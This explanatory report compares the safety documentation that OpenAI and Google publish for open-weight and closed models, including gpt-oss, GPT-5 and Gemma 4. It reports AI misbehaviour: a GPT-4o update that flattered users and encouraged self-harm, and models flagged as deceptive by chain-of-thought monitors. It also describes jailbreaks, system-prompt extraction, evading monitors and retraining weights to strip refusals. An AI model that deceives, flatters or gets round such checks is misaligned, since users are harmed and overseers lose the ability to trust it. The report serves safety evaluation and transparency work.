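# Published safety documentation for open and closed AI models from the same developer

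## What safety documents contain and how to compare them

Companies that build large AI models usually publish documents describing what a model is for, how well it performs, which dangers the company tested for and what it found. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each publish these documents for both their open models, which they give away, and their closed models, which they keep on their own computers. Comparing the two sets shows whether a company tells the public as much about its open models as about its closed ones.

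A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which software combines with a user's text to produce an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics card, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, even if its licence restricts their use. The term is narrower than "open source", since the developer usually keeps the training code and data private. A closed model runs only on machines that the developer or an approved host controls, and the public uses it through an app or a paid interface.

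A developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them, which matters for documentation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast that episode with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version, but the old copies would have kept working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that such a fix helps only where the people building on the model choose to adopt it.

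A developer also cannot impose filters or monitoring on copies of a model that run on other people's hardware. With its closed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can and does monitor all outside use that involves tools for misaligned behaviour (the model acting against its developers' intentions). A developer can supply a filter with open weights, but users can easily disable it, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

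So a firm has to rely more on the testing it does before an open release. Tests of a closed model with its filters on show roughly how it will behave for the public, but the same tests on open weights only cover copies that nobody has altered. However, outsiders can test downloaded weights as they please and fill some of the gaps in a poor safety document, which is much harder with a closed model.

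### The documents

A model card documents one model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one to two pages, with headings for intended and out-of-scope uses, evaluation data, results and ethical considerations. The paper includes sample cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, and it focuses mainly on whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Today's cards for general-purpose models keep much of that outline and add safety tests.

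A system card describes a model together with the filters, monitoring and product rules around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that a description of the model alone misses part of the risk, which arises from data, model and product together. OpenAI titled its gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build the systems around the model. Not every firm keeps to the distinction. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the phrase "this model card", so a document's contents are a better guide to what it covers than its title.

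Technical reports are longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares them to academic papers. They describe how a company built a model and how it performs, and sometimes include a safety section.

A safety framework is a firm's policy, not specific to any one model, on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control. In most of these areas it defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no countermeasures, and it commits Google to tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

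Google published the results of those tests for one flagship model in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind, the firm's AI division, says its model cards summarize results that its safety reports give in full. Anyone who read only the card would underestimate how much Google had published, so a fair comparison has to consider all the documents for a model together.

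### The reading grid

Left to themselves, developers write about different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five of them and found Meta's for Llama 4 strong on environmental footprint and fine-tuning, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 strong on outside attack testing and deception. Across 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, and safety-critical ones often less than half. A fixed set of questions makes such documents comparable. For the four firms here the grid has four items:

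- Content-safety evaluations test whether a model refuses or mishandles ordinary harmful requests, such as those involving hate or self-harm.
- Severe-risk evaluations test for abilities that could cause mass harm: chemical and biological, cyber, or loss of human control.
- Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do, such as deceiving or flattering its user, as distinct from what it is able to do.
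- The stated reasoning for release is the firm's account of why it judged the release acceptable.

A firm may argue that the model is too weak to do severe harm, or that its safeguards suffice. For open weights, it may also argue that the release adds little "marginal risk", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Google's framework also allows the argument that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

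Each item gets one of three marks. "Result with method" means the firm published a finding and enough about the test for an outsider to judge it or, for the reasoning, an argument and the evidence behind it. "Conclusion only" means the firm published a verdict without that support. "Absent" means the documents contain nothing on the item.

This grid is similar to, but coarser than, the scheme in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. STREAM has 28 criteria, including the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the human score for comparison. A report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all. STREAM counts only information in a single document, which is stricter than the grid's rule and would penalise Google for splitting its results between a card and a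 report.

An invented example shows how the marks differ. A developer tests a new model on 40 hacking challenges, 20 at student level and 20 at professional level. Each challenge requires breaking into a practice computer and finding a hidden string of text. The developer first trains the model not to refuse, then gives it standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each challenge. The model solves 17 of the student challenges and 3 of the professional ones. Before the test, the developer had decided that solving 10 professional challenges would be a warning sign.

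If the developer publishes all of this, the mark is "result with method". A reader can see that three successes out of 20 is well below the threshold of ten, and that the 95% confidence interval, about 5% to 36%, is also below 50%. The reader can also object that ten attempts are too few, since a real attacker might make thousands, or that practice machines are easier targets than defended ones. If the weights are open, someone can run similar challenges to see whether they get a similar score. The detail about refusals also matters. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that give results only for models with their safeguards on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be once someone bypasses those safeguards.

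If the developer writes only that it "evaluated cyber risk and the model did not reach our threshold", the disclosure is rated "conclusion only". The reader knows that the firm claims to have tested the model and found it below the threshold, and can look up the threshold if the firm has published it. But the reader can't tell whether the model solved 3 professional challenges or 9, or whether it refused throughout. A score without further detail, such as "50% on our internal cyber test", gets the same rating. That score would be accurate here, since the model solved 20 of 40 challenges, but it wouldn't show the gap between the student and professional results.

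If the documents never mention cyber risk, the mark is "absent", and the reader cannot tell from them whether the developer tested for it.

Page counts are a quick but misleading way to compare safety documents. The gpt-oss card reaches its contributor list on page 31, and most of its first ten pages cover architecture and performance. When Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a governance expert quoted in Fortune found its safety information "meager". Google had also promised a fuller technical report, so the page count depended on when one counted and which documents one included. Counting safety vocabulary is not much better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had safety-specific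 fields, but the safety sections frequently relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests.

### Work done and work published

In all three versions of the invented case, the developer ran the same test and got the same result. The grid records only what became public, so a thin document does not prove that the developer did little testing. For example, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson told them on April 2 that the model had been through "pre-release testing", and that there was still no card a week later. A reader looking for the card then would have had nothing to mark in the grid, though Google said it had tested the model.

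In their own survey of what open-weight developers report, Casper and colleagues likewise warn that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". They offer three possible explanations for the gaps they found. Developers may not be using the safeguards, they may be using them without writing about it, or the methods may not yet work well enough to use. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) includes a similar caution about its audit of 14 image and video generators, several of which had no public card.

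Some omissions are reasonable, since details of a weapons-related test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a firm withholding such details show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. If a firm publishes neither the details nor a statement, readers cannot tell whether the omission reflects caution or neglect.

Even a full document is limited as evidence. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard while describing a badly flawed test, and *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that outsiders can have difficulty verifying what model and system cards contain. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under test and its developer's disclosure as separate layers of evidence, never as one safety score. The grid covers only disclosure,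 which is still useful because people deciding whether to build on an open-weight model often have little other information from the developer.

### Confounds and matched pairs

Open and closed models are hard to compare in general because different companies make them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that five developers whose flagship (their most capable public model) has open weights, including Meta and IBM, scored higher on average than eight whose flagship is closed, including Google and OpenAI. The gap may reflect the habits of particular firms as much as openness. Chae and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, since the amount of safety documentation in their 500 cards varied by developer and had practically no relation to how often people downloaded the model.

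Comparing models from one developer removes that problem but leaves others. Open-weight models are often smaller and weaker than the same firm's closed ones, and a firm has less reason to test a weak model for severe risks. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new "frontier" model, which it defines as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. For lesser models, Google "may" run a lighter check. A small open model's severe-risk section could therefore be short simply because the model is small. But size is only a rough guide to ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological know-how.

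Closed models also come with products that need their own tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for ChatGPT's image generator that covers safeguards and the marking of images' origin, matters that do not arise for a text-only model like gpt-oss. Dates also affect comparisons, because reporting habits change fast. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing an open model from one year with a closed model from the next would therefore show a difference that openness did not cause.

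A matched pair is an open and a closed model from one developer, close in date and, where possible, in capability. Pairing holds the developer constant and reduces differences in date and capability, but the criteria for choosing a pair can conflict. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the card for the open Gemma 4 is dated 2 April 2026. The closest earlier Gemini card is for 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model, and is dated 3 March; the card for the more capable 3.1 Pro is dated 19 February. Flash-Lite is closer to Gemma 4 in date and probably in capability, while Pro better shows how much Google publishes when the stakes are higher. Either choice is defensible, but the results of the comparison may differ.

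Pairing open and closed models also cannot correct for how a firm decides which models to open. If the firm releases weights only when its tests suggest that a model is too weak to do much harm, the open model in each pair will tend to be the less dangerous one, whichever closed model it is paired with.

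## OpenAI: gpt-oss beside its closed models

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, and its new closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. Both releases came with a safety document. On tests of mathematics, science and coding, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored close to o4-mini, the smaller of two closed reasoning models it had launched that April. GPT-5 was stronger than both o4-mini and the larger model, o3. The gpt-oss card also allows a comparison between an open and a closed model of similar ability, because it lists o4-mini's scores beside those of gpt-oss on most of the safety tests.

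### Why OpenAI calls it a model card

OpenAI usually publishes a system card for its closed models. It called the gpt-oss document a model card because other people would build and run the systems around the model. OpenAI adds that some of these developers will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its own products. The scores in the card therefore measure the model without those protections.

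This justifies leaving out a chapter on filters, monitoring and account bans, but not tests of the model itself, which OpenAI can run as easily on open weights as on closed ones.

### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

When it launched gpt-oss, OpenAI said the models performed about as well as its frontier models on internal safety benchmarks, a claim that the published tables support in part.

OpenAI used two sets of harmful requests. For both, another AI model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's content policy. The older set has become too easy. On it, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and GPT-4o all score above 95% in every category, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. The newer set, called Production Benchmarks, has longer conversations that resemble real use.

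On the older set, gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini in two of eight categories, both by less than one percentage point. OpenAI writes that both gpt-oss models "tend to significantly outperform" o4-mini on the newer set. That is a fair description of gpt-oss-120b, which scores higher than o4-mini in nine of 11 categories, ties on extremism and scores lower on violent wrongdoing. It is a generous description of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which scores higher in seven categories and is within half a point in three more, but falls ten points behind on violent wrongdoing.

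The jailbreak test wraps a harmful request in a known trick for getting past refusals. Both open models score within two points of o4-mini in all four categories.

| Test (percent) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks, plain average of 11 categories (higher is better) | 88.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Production Benchmarks, violent wrongdoing (higher is better) | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
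| Jailbreaks, violence prompts (higher is better) | 98.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Keeping the system message secret (higher is better) | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message (higher is better) | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA (lower is better) | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| Wrong answers on PersonQA (lower is better) | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |

The card doesn't give the number of prompts per category or any margins of error. If a category had 100 prompts, a score of 83% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and several of the gaps between models could be due to chance. The test conversations are also private, so an outsider with the weights can't rerun the test. The jailbreak test is easier to check, because OpenAI based it on a public benchmark, StrongReject.

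### Instruction hierarchy and hallucination

The claim of parity fails on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source for cases where they conflict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize the system message, written by whoever runs the model, over messages from an app's developer, and the developer's messages over the user's. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say the phrase without meeting the condition. The user succeeds 22% of the time with gpt-oss-120b, 36% with gpt-oss-20b, and 8% with o4-mini. In another test, the user tries to extract the text of the system message, and succeeds 17% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and less than 1% with o4-mini.

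gpt-oss-120b does better than o4-mini at protecting a password in a developer's message, succeeding 100% of the time compared with 95%. But the larger failures matter more for an open model than they would for a closed one, because OpenAI leaves safeguards to the people who build on gpt-oss, and a system message is one of the cheapest they have. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may be less able to stop a jailbreak with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It says the cause needs more research and notes that developers can retrain the weights to resist the attacks they meet. Retraining takes more skill and money than writing a system message.

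The gpt-oss models also make more factual errors. OpenAI tested for these without web access, using SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 30% of questions correctly and 49% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 36% correctly and 36% wrongly. The models presumably declined to answer the rest, 21% for gpt-oss-120b and 28% for o4-mini, so part of the difference seems to be that gpt-oss-120b guesses more often. OpenAI expected a gap because smaller models store less factual knowledge, and it says web search reduces such errors. On BBQ, a public test of social bias, gpt-oss-120b does somewhat better than o4-mini on ambiguous questions and somewhat worse on the others.

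OpenAI's claim holds for refusing harmful requests and resisting known jailbreaks, but not for keeping control of a deployed model or for factual reliability. OpenAI reports both shortfalls plainly in the card. The word "frontier" also overstates the comparison, because the content-safety tables compare gpt-oss with o4-mini and GPT-4o but leave out o3, which was then the stronger reasoning model. The card does include o3 in its capability and severe-risk charts.

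### Unfiltered reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI had found that reading these steps can help catch misbehaviour, and that a model trained to avoid "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the chains of thought of either gpt-oss model. It hoped developers would build monitors to read them and researchers would study them.

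The drawback is that the reasoning can contain made-up content and language that OpenAI's safety policies would not allow in an answer. OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. This warning is useful, though less necessary for a closed model because OpenAI controls what its own users see. The card has no figure for how often the reasoning contains such material, and no test of how well a monitor reading it would catch misbehaviour.

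### Severe-risk tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold and a higher "Critical" one. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b as released did not reach High in any of the three. It also retrained the model for biology and for cyber, as an attacker might, and concluded that those versions did not reach High either.

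For biology, OpenAI describes five tests. The first asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the gpt-oss models seemed able to pull together information on all of them. The other four have human scores for comparison:

| Test | Questions | Human score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Average 40% | All above |
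| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, on errors planted in published lab procedures | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | All below both |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice, never published | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | All in between |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on procedures that scientists had used themselves | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | All below |

The models did well on tests that required them to recall or recognise an answer, and worse on open-ended tests that required them to work out, in their own words, why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's conclusion relies on the open-ended tests and on the fact that a text-only model can't see what is happening in a laboratory. An outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would have left a major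 gap.

OpenAI also describes its cyber tests in enough detail to judge them. It gave the models standard hacking tools and more than 100 public challenges at three levels, though it no longer reports the high-school level because those challenges are too easy. A model tries each challenge 16 times, and the score is the estimated chance that at least one of 12 tries would succeed. By the usual formula, solving a challenge once in 16 tries earns 75% credit, and solving it twice earns 95%. This gives a lot of weight to rare successes, which is appropriate when a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI calls the results a likely lower bound, since better tools around the model could raise them. In a harder test, the models had to attack five simulated computer networks from start to finish, and none completed any of them, even with hints.

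To assess the models' capacity for self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether they could fix software faults, reproduce code changes made by its own staff and replicate published AI research. gpt-oss-120b fixed 62% of the software faults, and o4-mini fixed 68%. The gpt-oss models came within two points of o4-mini on the staff code changes.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what open models could already do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during testing. On most tests at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b was best on some. On the long-form biology questions, the gpt-oss models had web access and some had undergone hostile retraining, while the rivals had neither. This gave gpt-oss an advantage, so the rivals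 that still came close strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. The argument depends on timing, since part of the evidence for it did not exist when OpenAI began testing.

OpenAI could rely on safeguards when it released closed models that summer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published 19 days before gpt-oss, the company treated a closed model that can browse and run code as High in biology and chemistry, and switched on the safeguards that go with that rating. It took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model. Its case for releasing gpt-oss rested instead on showing that the model was below High, even after retraining, which probably explains why the severe-risk section is the fullest safety section in the gpt-oss card.

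### What each card has that the other lacks

The most important addition in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is its tests of behaviour. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5 flattered users, and whether it was honest when a tool it needed was broken or a coding task was impossible. OpenAI also ran a monitor over chains of thought from real ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged about 2% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, compared with nearly 5% for o3. The gpt-oss card has no test of flattery or deception.

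OpenAI could not have repeated the measurement on ChatGPT conversations for gpt-oss, because the model had no users yet. But it could have given gpt-oss a broken tool or an impossible coding task, since it had those tests ready the same week. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission. Cost or priorities may explain it, but the openness of the weights and the difference between a model card and a system card do not. A developer choosing a model in August 2025 would have had to wait for outsiders to run such tests.

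Other differences between the cards follow from differences between the products. The GPT-5 card covers image inputs, which gpt-oss doesn't accept, and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or connected accounts. The gpt-oss card has only a small version of the hidden-instruction test, in the "access granted" exercise. The GPT-5 card also describes at length the safeguards for biological risk, including automated filters and action against users' accounts.

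Only the gpt-oss card covers the hostile retraining and the comparison with other firms' open models. It also gives much more detail about how OpenAI built the model, including the number of parameters, the layout of the network and the computing time for gpt-oss-120b, which was 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI published none of this for GPT-5. The parameter count and layout would have been hard to hide, since anyone can inspect the downloaded files, but OpenAI could have withheld the computing time. The card also says that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove some hazardous biological material from the training data, but not how much they removed or what difference they made.

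### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that it made by training the two gpt-oss models further. A developer gives the model a written content policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's technical report compares the new models with the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but it ran its chat safety tests on the models because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way.

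OpenAI did not repeat the severe-risk tests, arguing that the extra training had included no new biological or cyber data and so its worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied. That is plausible for a model trained to sort text, and repeating the tests would have been expensive and yielded little information. But OpenAI did not test its assumption that the extra training had no effect on dangerous abilities, so the severe-risk item counts as "conclusion only" on the grid. Testing for misuse outside the intended purpose is sensible for any open release, however narrow.

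### Closed documentation since August 2025

OpenAI kept adding to the GPT-5 documents after launch. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from 3 October. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on the update and reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. It also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, scored the same way as the harmful-request tests in the gpt-oss card. OpenAI could have run the new test on gpt-oss and published the scores, but it released no matching addendum.

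The difference was much larger by the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a chapter on alignment that begins on page 20 and one on "monitorability" on pages 43 to 70. Together they are longer than the entire gpt-oss card. The alignment chapter covers whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about code or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work settings. It also covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The chapter includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

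Monitorability is how well a monitor, meaning someone reading a model's chain of thought, can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it for GPT-6 Astra under ordinary conditions and again when the model was trying to evade the monitor. In 2025, OpenAI had presented gpt-oss's chain of thought, which it had not directly supervised in training, as an opportunity for developers to build their own monitors, but it published no measurement of how well they would work. Monitorability results would be among the most useful that OpenAI could add to the gpt-oss card, and it already has methods for producing them.

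The newest document on the closed models is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. It covers two models, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a frontier model for the hardest projects and an efficient one for everyday work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both models as Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. The card has separate sections on the tests for High and Critical biological ability, a section on how OpenAI uses the models internally, and threat models describing how harm might occur. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds an outside account of the biology tests.

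OpenAI also moved the severe-risk material forward. In September it was chapter 10 and began on page 71. It is chapter 2 in the outline that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) follows in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He says he skipped many parts of the card that looked as expected, which suggests that some of the added length adds little new information.

Higher ratings explain some of this growth. OpenAI has to describe safeguards for a model it rates as Critical, and it had no such duty for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections at three stages: containment during research, testing and monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. OpenAI has little control over the last stage when a model's weights are open. But the chapters on deception and monitorability concern how a model behaves, and much of their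 content would also apply to a weaker open model.

Revisions are also easier to trace for the closed models. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI changed the card's alignment section and listed the changes in a dated log. Among other changes, it clarified which tests it had built after training and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

The gpt-oss card has no such log. OpenAI's web copy, still dated 5 August 2025 in June 2026, includes a sentence missing from the PDF about OpenAI using jailbreak prompts to stop the rival open models from refusing in the long-form biology test. Refusals would have made those models look weaker than they were, and someone who reads only the PDF can't rule that out. OpenAI appears not to have released a newer general-purpose open-weight model by early December 2026, so the August 2025 card remains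 its main safety document for an open model.

### The filled grid

The marks below compare the August 2025 pair. The last column lists subjects that are missing from the gpt-oss card but that OpenAI covered in later documents for its closed models. The "absent" mark for behaviour refers to deception and flattery. Gpt-oss would get a higher mark on that row if behaviour included hallucination and the instruction hierarchy.

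| Item | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Covered in later closed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety evaluations | Result with method, without sample sizes | Result with method | Emotional reliance, users under 18, simulated mental-health conversations |
| Severe-risk evaluations | Result with method, including hostile retraining | Result with method, without hostile retraining | Tests for Critical biological and cyber ability |
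| Behaviour evaluations | Absent | Result with method | Obeying restrictions, metagaming, monitorability |
| Stated reasoning for release | Result with method: below High, and little added to existing open models | Result with method: treated as High, with safeguards | Threat models for AI self-improvement, internal use |

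## Google: Gemma beside Gemini

Google's current family of general-purpose open-weight models is Gemma 4, whose model card dates from 2 April 2026. Its five models range from one small enough for a phone to one with 31 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page, they are based on the research and technology behind Gemini 3, a closed family. The closed flagship closest in date is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card Google published six weeks earlier.

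Google DeepMind writes in the Gemma card that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". OpenAI made a similar claim for gpt-oss and published tables that let readers check it, but Google has published none for Gemma 4. Google's documents contain some evidence for the claim on ordinary harmful requests, but none on severe risks.

### What Google reports for Gemma 4

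The safety results in the card fill one paragraph. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which followed in July, repeats them with more text on governance and ethics but adds no new safety results.

In the report, Google describes "major improvements in every category of content safety relative to previous Gemma models". It says they are much safer than Gemma 3 and 3n, with few unjustified refusals. For text and image prompts, at every model size, "the models produced minimal policy violations". Google gives no violation rate, number of prompts or figure for the size of the improvement. Someone building an app for children would want to know whether violations fell, for example, from 40% of prompts to 10% or from 4% to 1%, since either could be called a major improvement.

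Google names five kinds of prohibited content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. "Dangerous content" includes promoting suicide and giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so help with a weapon would presumably count. A model with a low violation rate in this category usually declines to produce such content but may still have the knowledge to do so. That knowledge matters more in an open model, because users can train away the refusals.

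Google ran all these tests with its safety filters off, which was the right choice for open weights.

Google gives a single safety summary for the Gemma 4 models, though they differ a great deal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model answers 84% correctly and the smallest 43%. OpenAI scored its two gpt-oss models separately and found differences that a single summary like Google's would not show. Three of the five Gemma 4 models also accept audio, for which Google reports no safety result. Google also released pre-trained versions, which lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse, and compressed versions for phones and home computers. It doesn't say whether the safety tests covered either.

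Like gpt-oss, Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI warns about showing gpt-oss's reasoning to users, but the safety section of Google's report has no similar warning and includes no test of deception or flattery.

Neither document contains results from chemical, biological or cyber tests. The only sentence relevant to such tests is in the technical report, where Google writes that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" and upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google doesn't say whether it ran any tests under the framework, or which ones. The report cites the 2024 blog post that introduced the framework, although Google had revised the framework three times by the time it published the report.

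There is no severe-risk result for Gemma 4, so coverage cannot have grown since Gemma 3 was released in March 2025, but the models' abilities have grown a lot. Gemma 3's largest model scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, half its successor's score. On Terminal Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks, the score rose from 4% to 36%. Even a firm finding that Gemma 3 knew too little to be dangerous would therefore be weak evidence about Gemma 4.

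Google says little about why it released the weights. It writes that it shares such models only when confident that "the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It mentions general benefits, such as wider access to the technology, and general risks, such as bias and misinformation, but does not weigh them for Gemma 4. It also promises to keep "monitoring downstream model usage", but does not explain how it could monitor copies on other people's machines.

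Google could have argued, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that releasing Gemma 4 would add little to what existing open models could do, but it would have had to address hardware cost as well as capability. Google's report includes a June 2026 ranking from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and seven open-weight models in the table rank above the largest Gemma 4 model. Those seven have at least 744 billion parameters each and need expensive hardware, while a compressed copy of Gemma 4 31B takes up about 19 gigabytes. A model that many more people can run might add risk even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

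### What Google reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long. Because Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the training data, safety policies, evaluation approach and mitigations.

On ordinary harmful requests, Google publishes only a little more for Gemini than for Gemma. The card lists five automated tests and gives the change in each score since Gemini 3 Pro, in percentage points:

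| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, change from Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | +0.10 | "Minimal" violations, "major" improvement |
| Prompts in several languages | +0.11 | No separate result |
| Image prompts | −0.33 | "Minimal" violations, "major" improvement |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02 | No result |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 | "Low" |

These figures show that little changed, but not how often either Gemini model breaks the rules. The direction of each change is also hard to tell, because Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red. It labels the first two changes "non-egregious", which suggests that they are small increases in violations. If so, they fit poorly with its summary that the new model outperforms the old one on safety, although changes this small hardly matter. Google also warns that it has improved the tests, so readers can't compare the results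 with those in earlier cards, or add up the changes across cards to see how safety has changed over several generations.

Specialists from outside the development team also manually red-teamed the model. Google reports that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and was about as safe overall as Gemini 3 Pro, but the model card doesn't give the thresholds or the scores.

The severe-risk section is much more detailed. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level in its framework. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach any critical level, and it crossed the alert threshold only for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had done.

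| Area | Finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Figures in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accurate and usable information, but incomplete for the critical stages | None |
| Cyber | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro; past the alert threshold | None |
| Manipulation | Changed people's beliefs more than a comparison without AI did | Highest odds ratio 3.6, same as Gemini 3 Pro |
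| AI research | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, below the alert threshold | 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 |
| Misalignment | Much better at some situational-awareness tests, inconsistent on others | Almost 100% on three challenges |

The odds ratio of 3.6 for manipulation means that if 10% of the comparison group changed their minds, about 29% of people would do so after talking to the model. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human reference solution. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

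A number would have been most useful for cyber, because the model was already past the alert threshold and had become more capable. Google reports that the model remained below the critical level but does not say by how much. Google also tested it with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on each answer, and found no sign of greater cyber ability.

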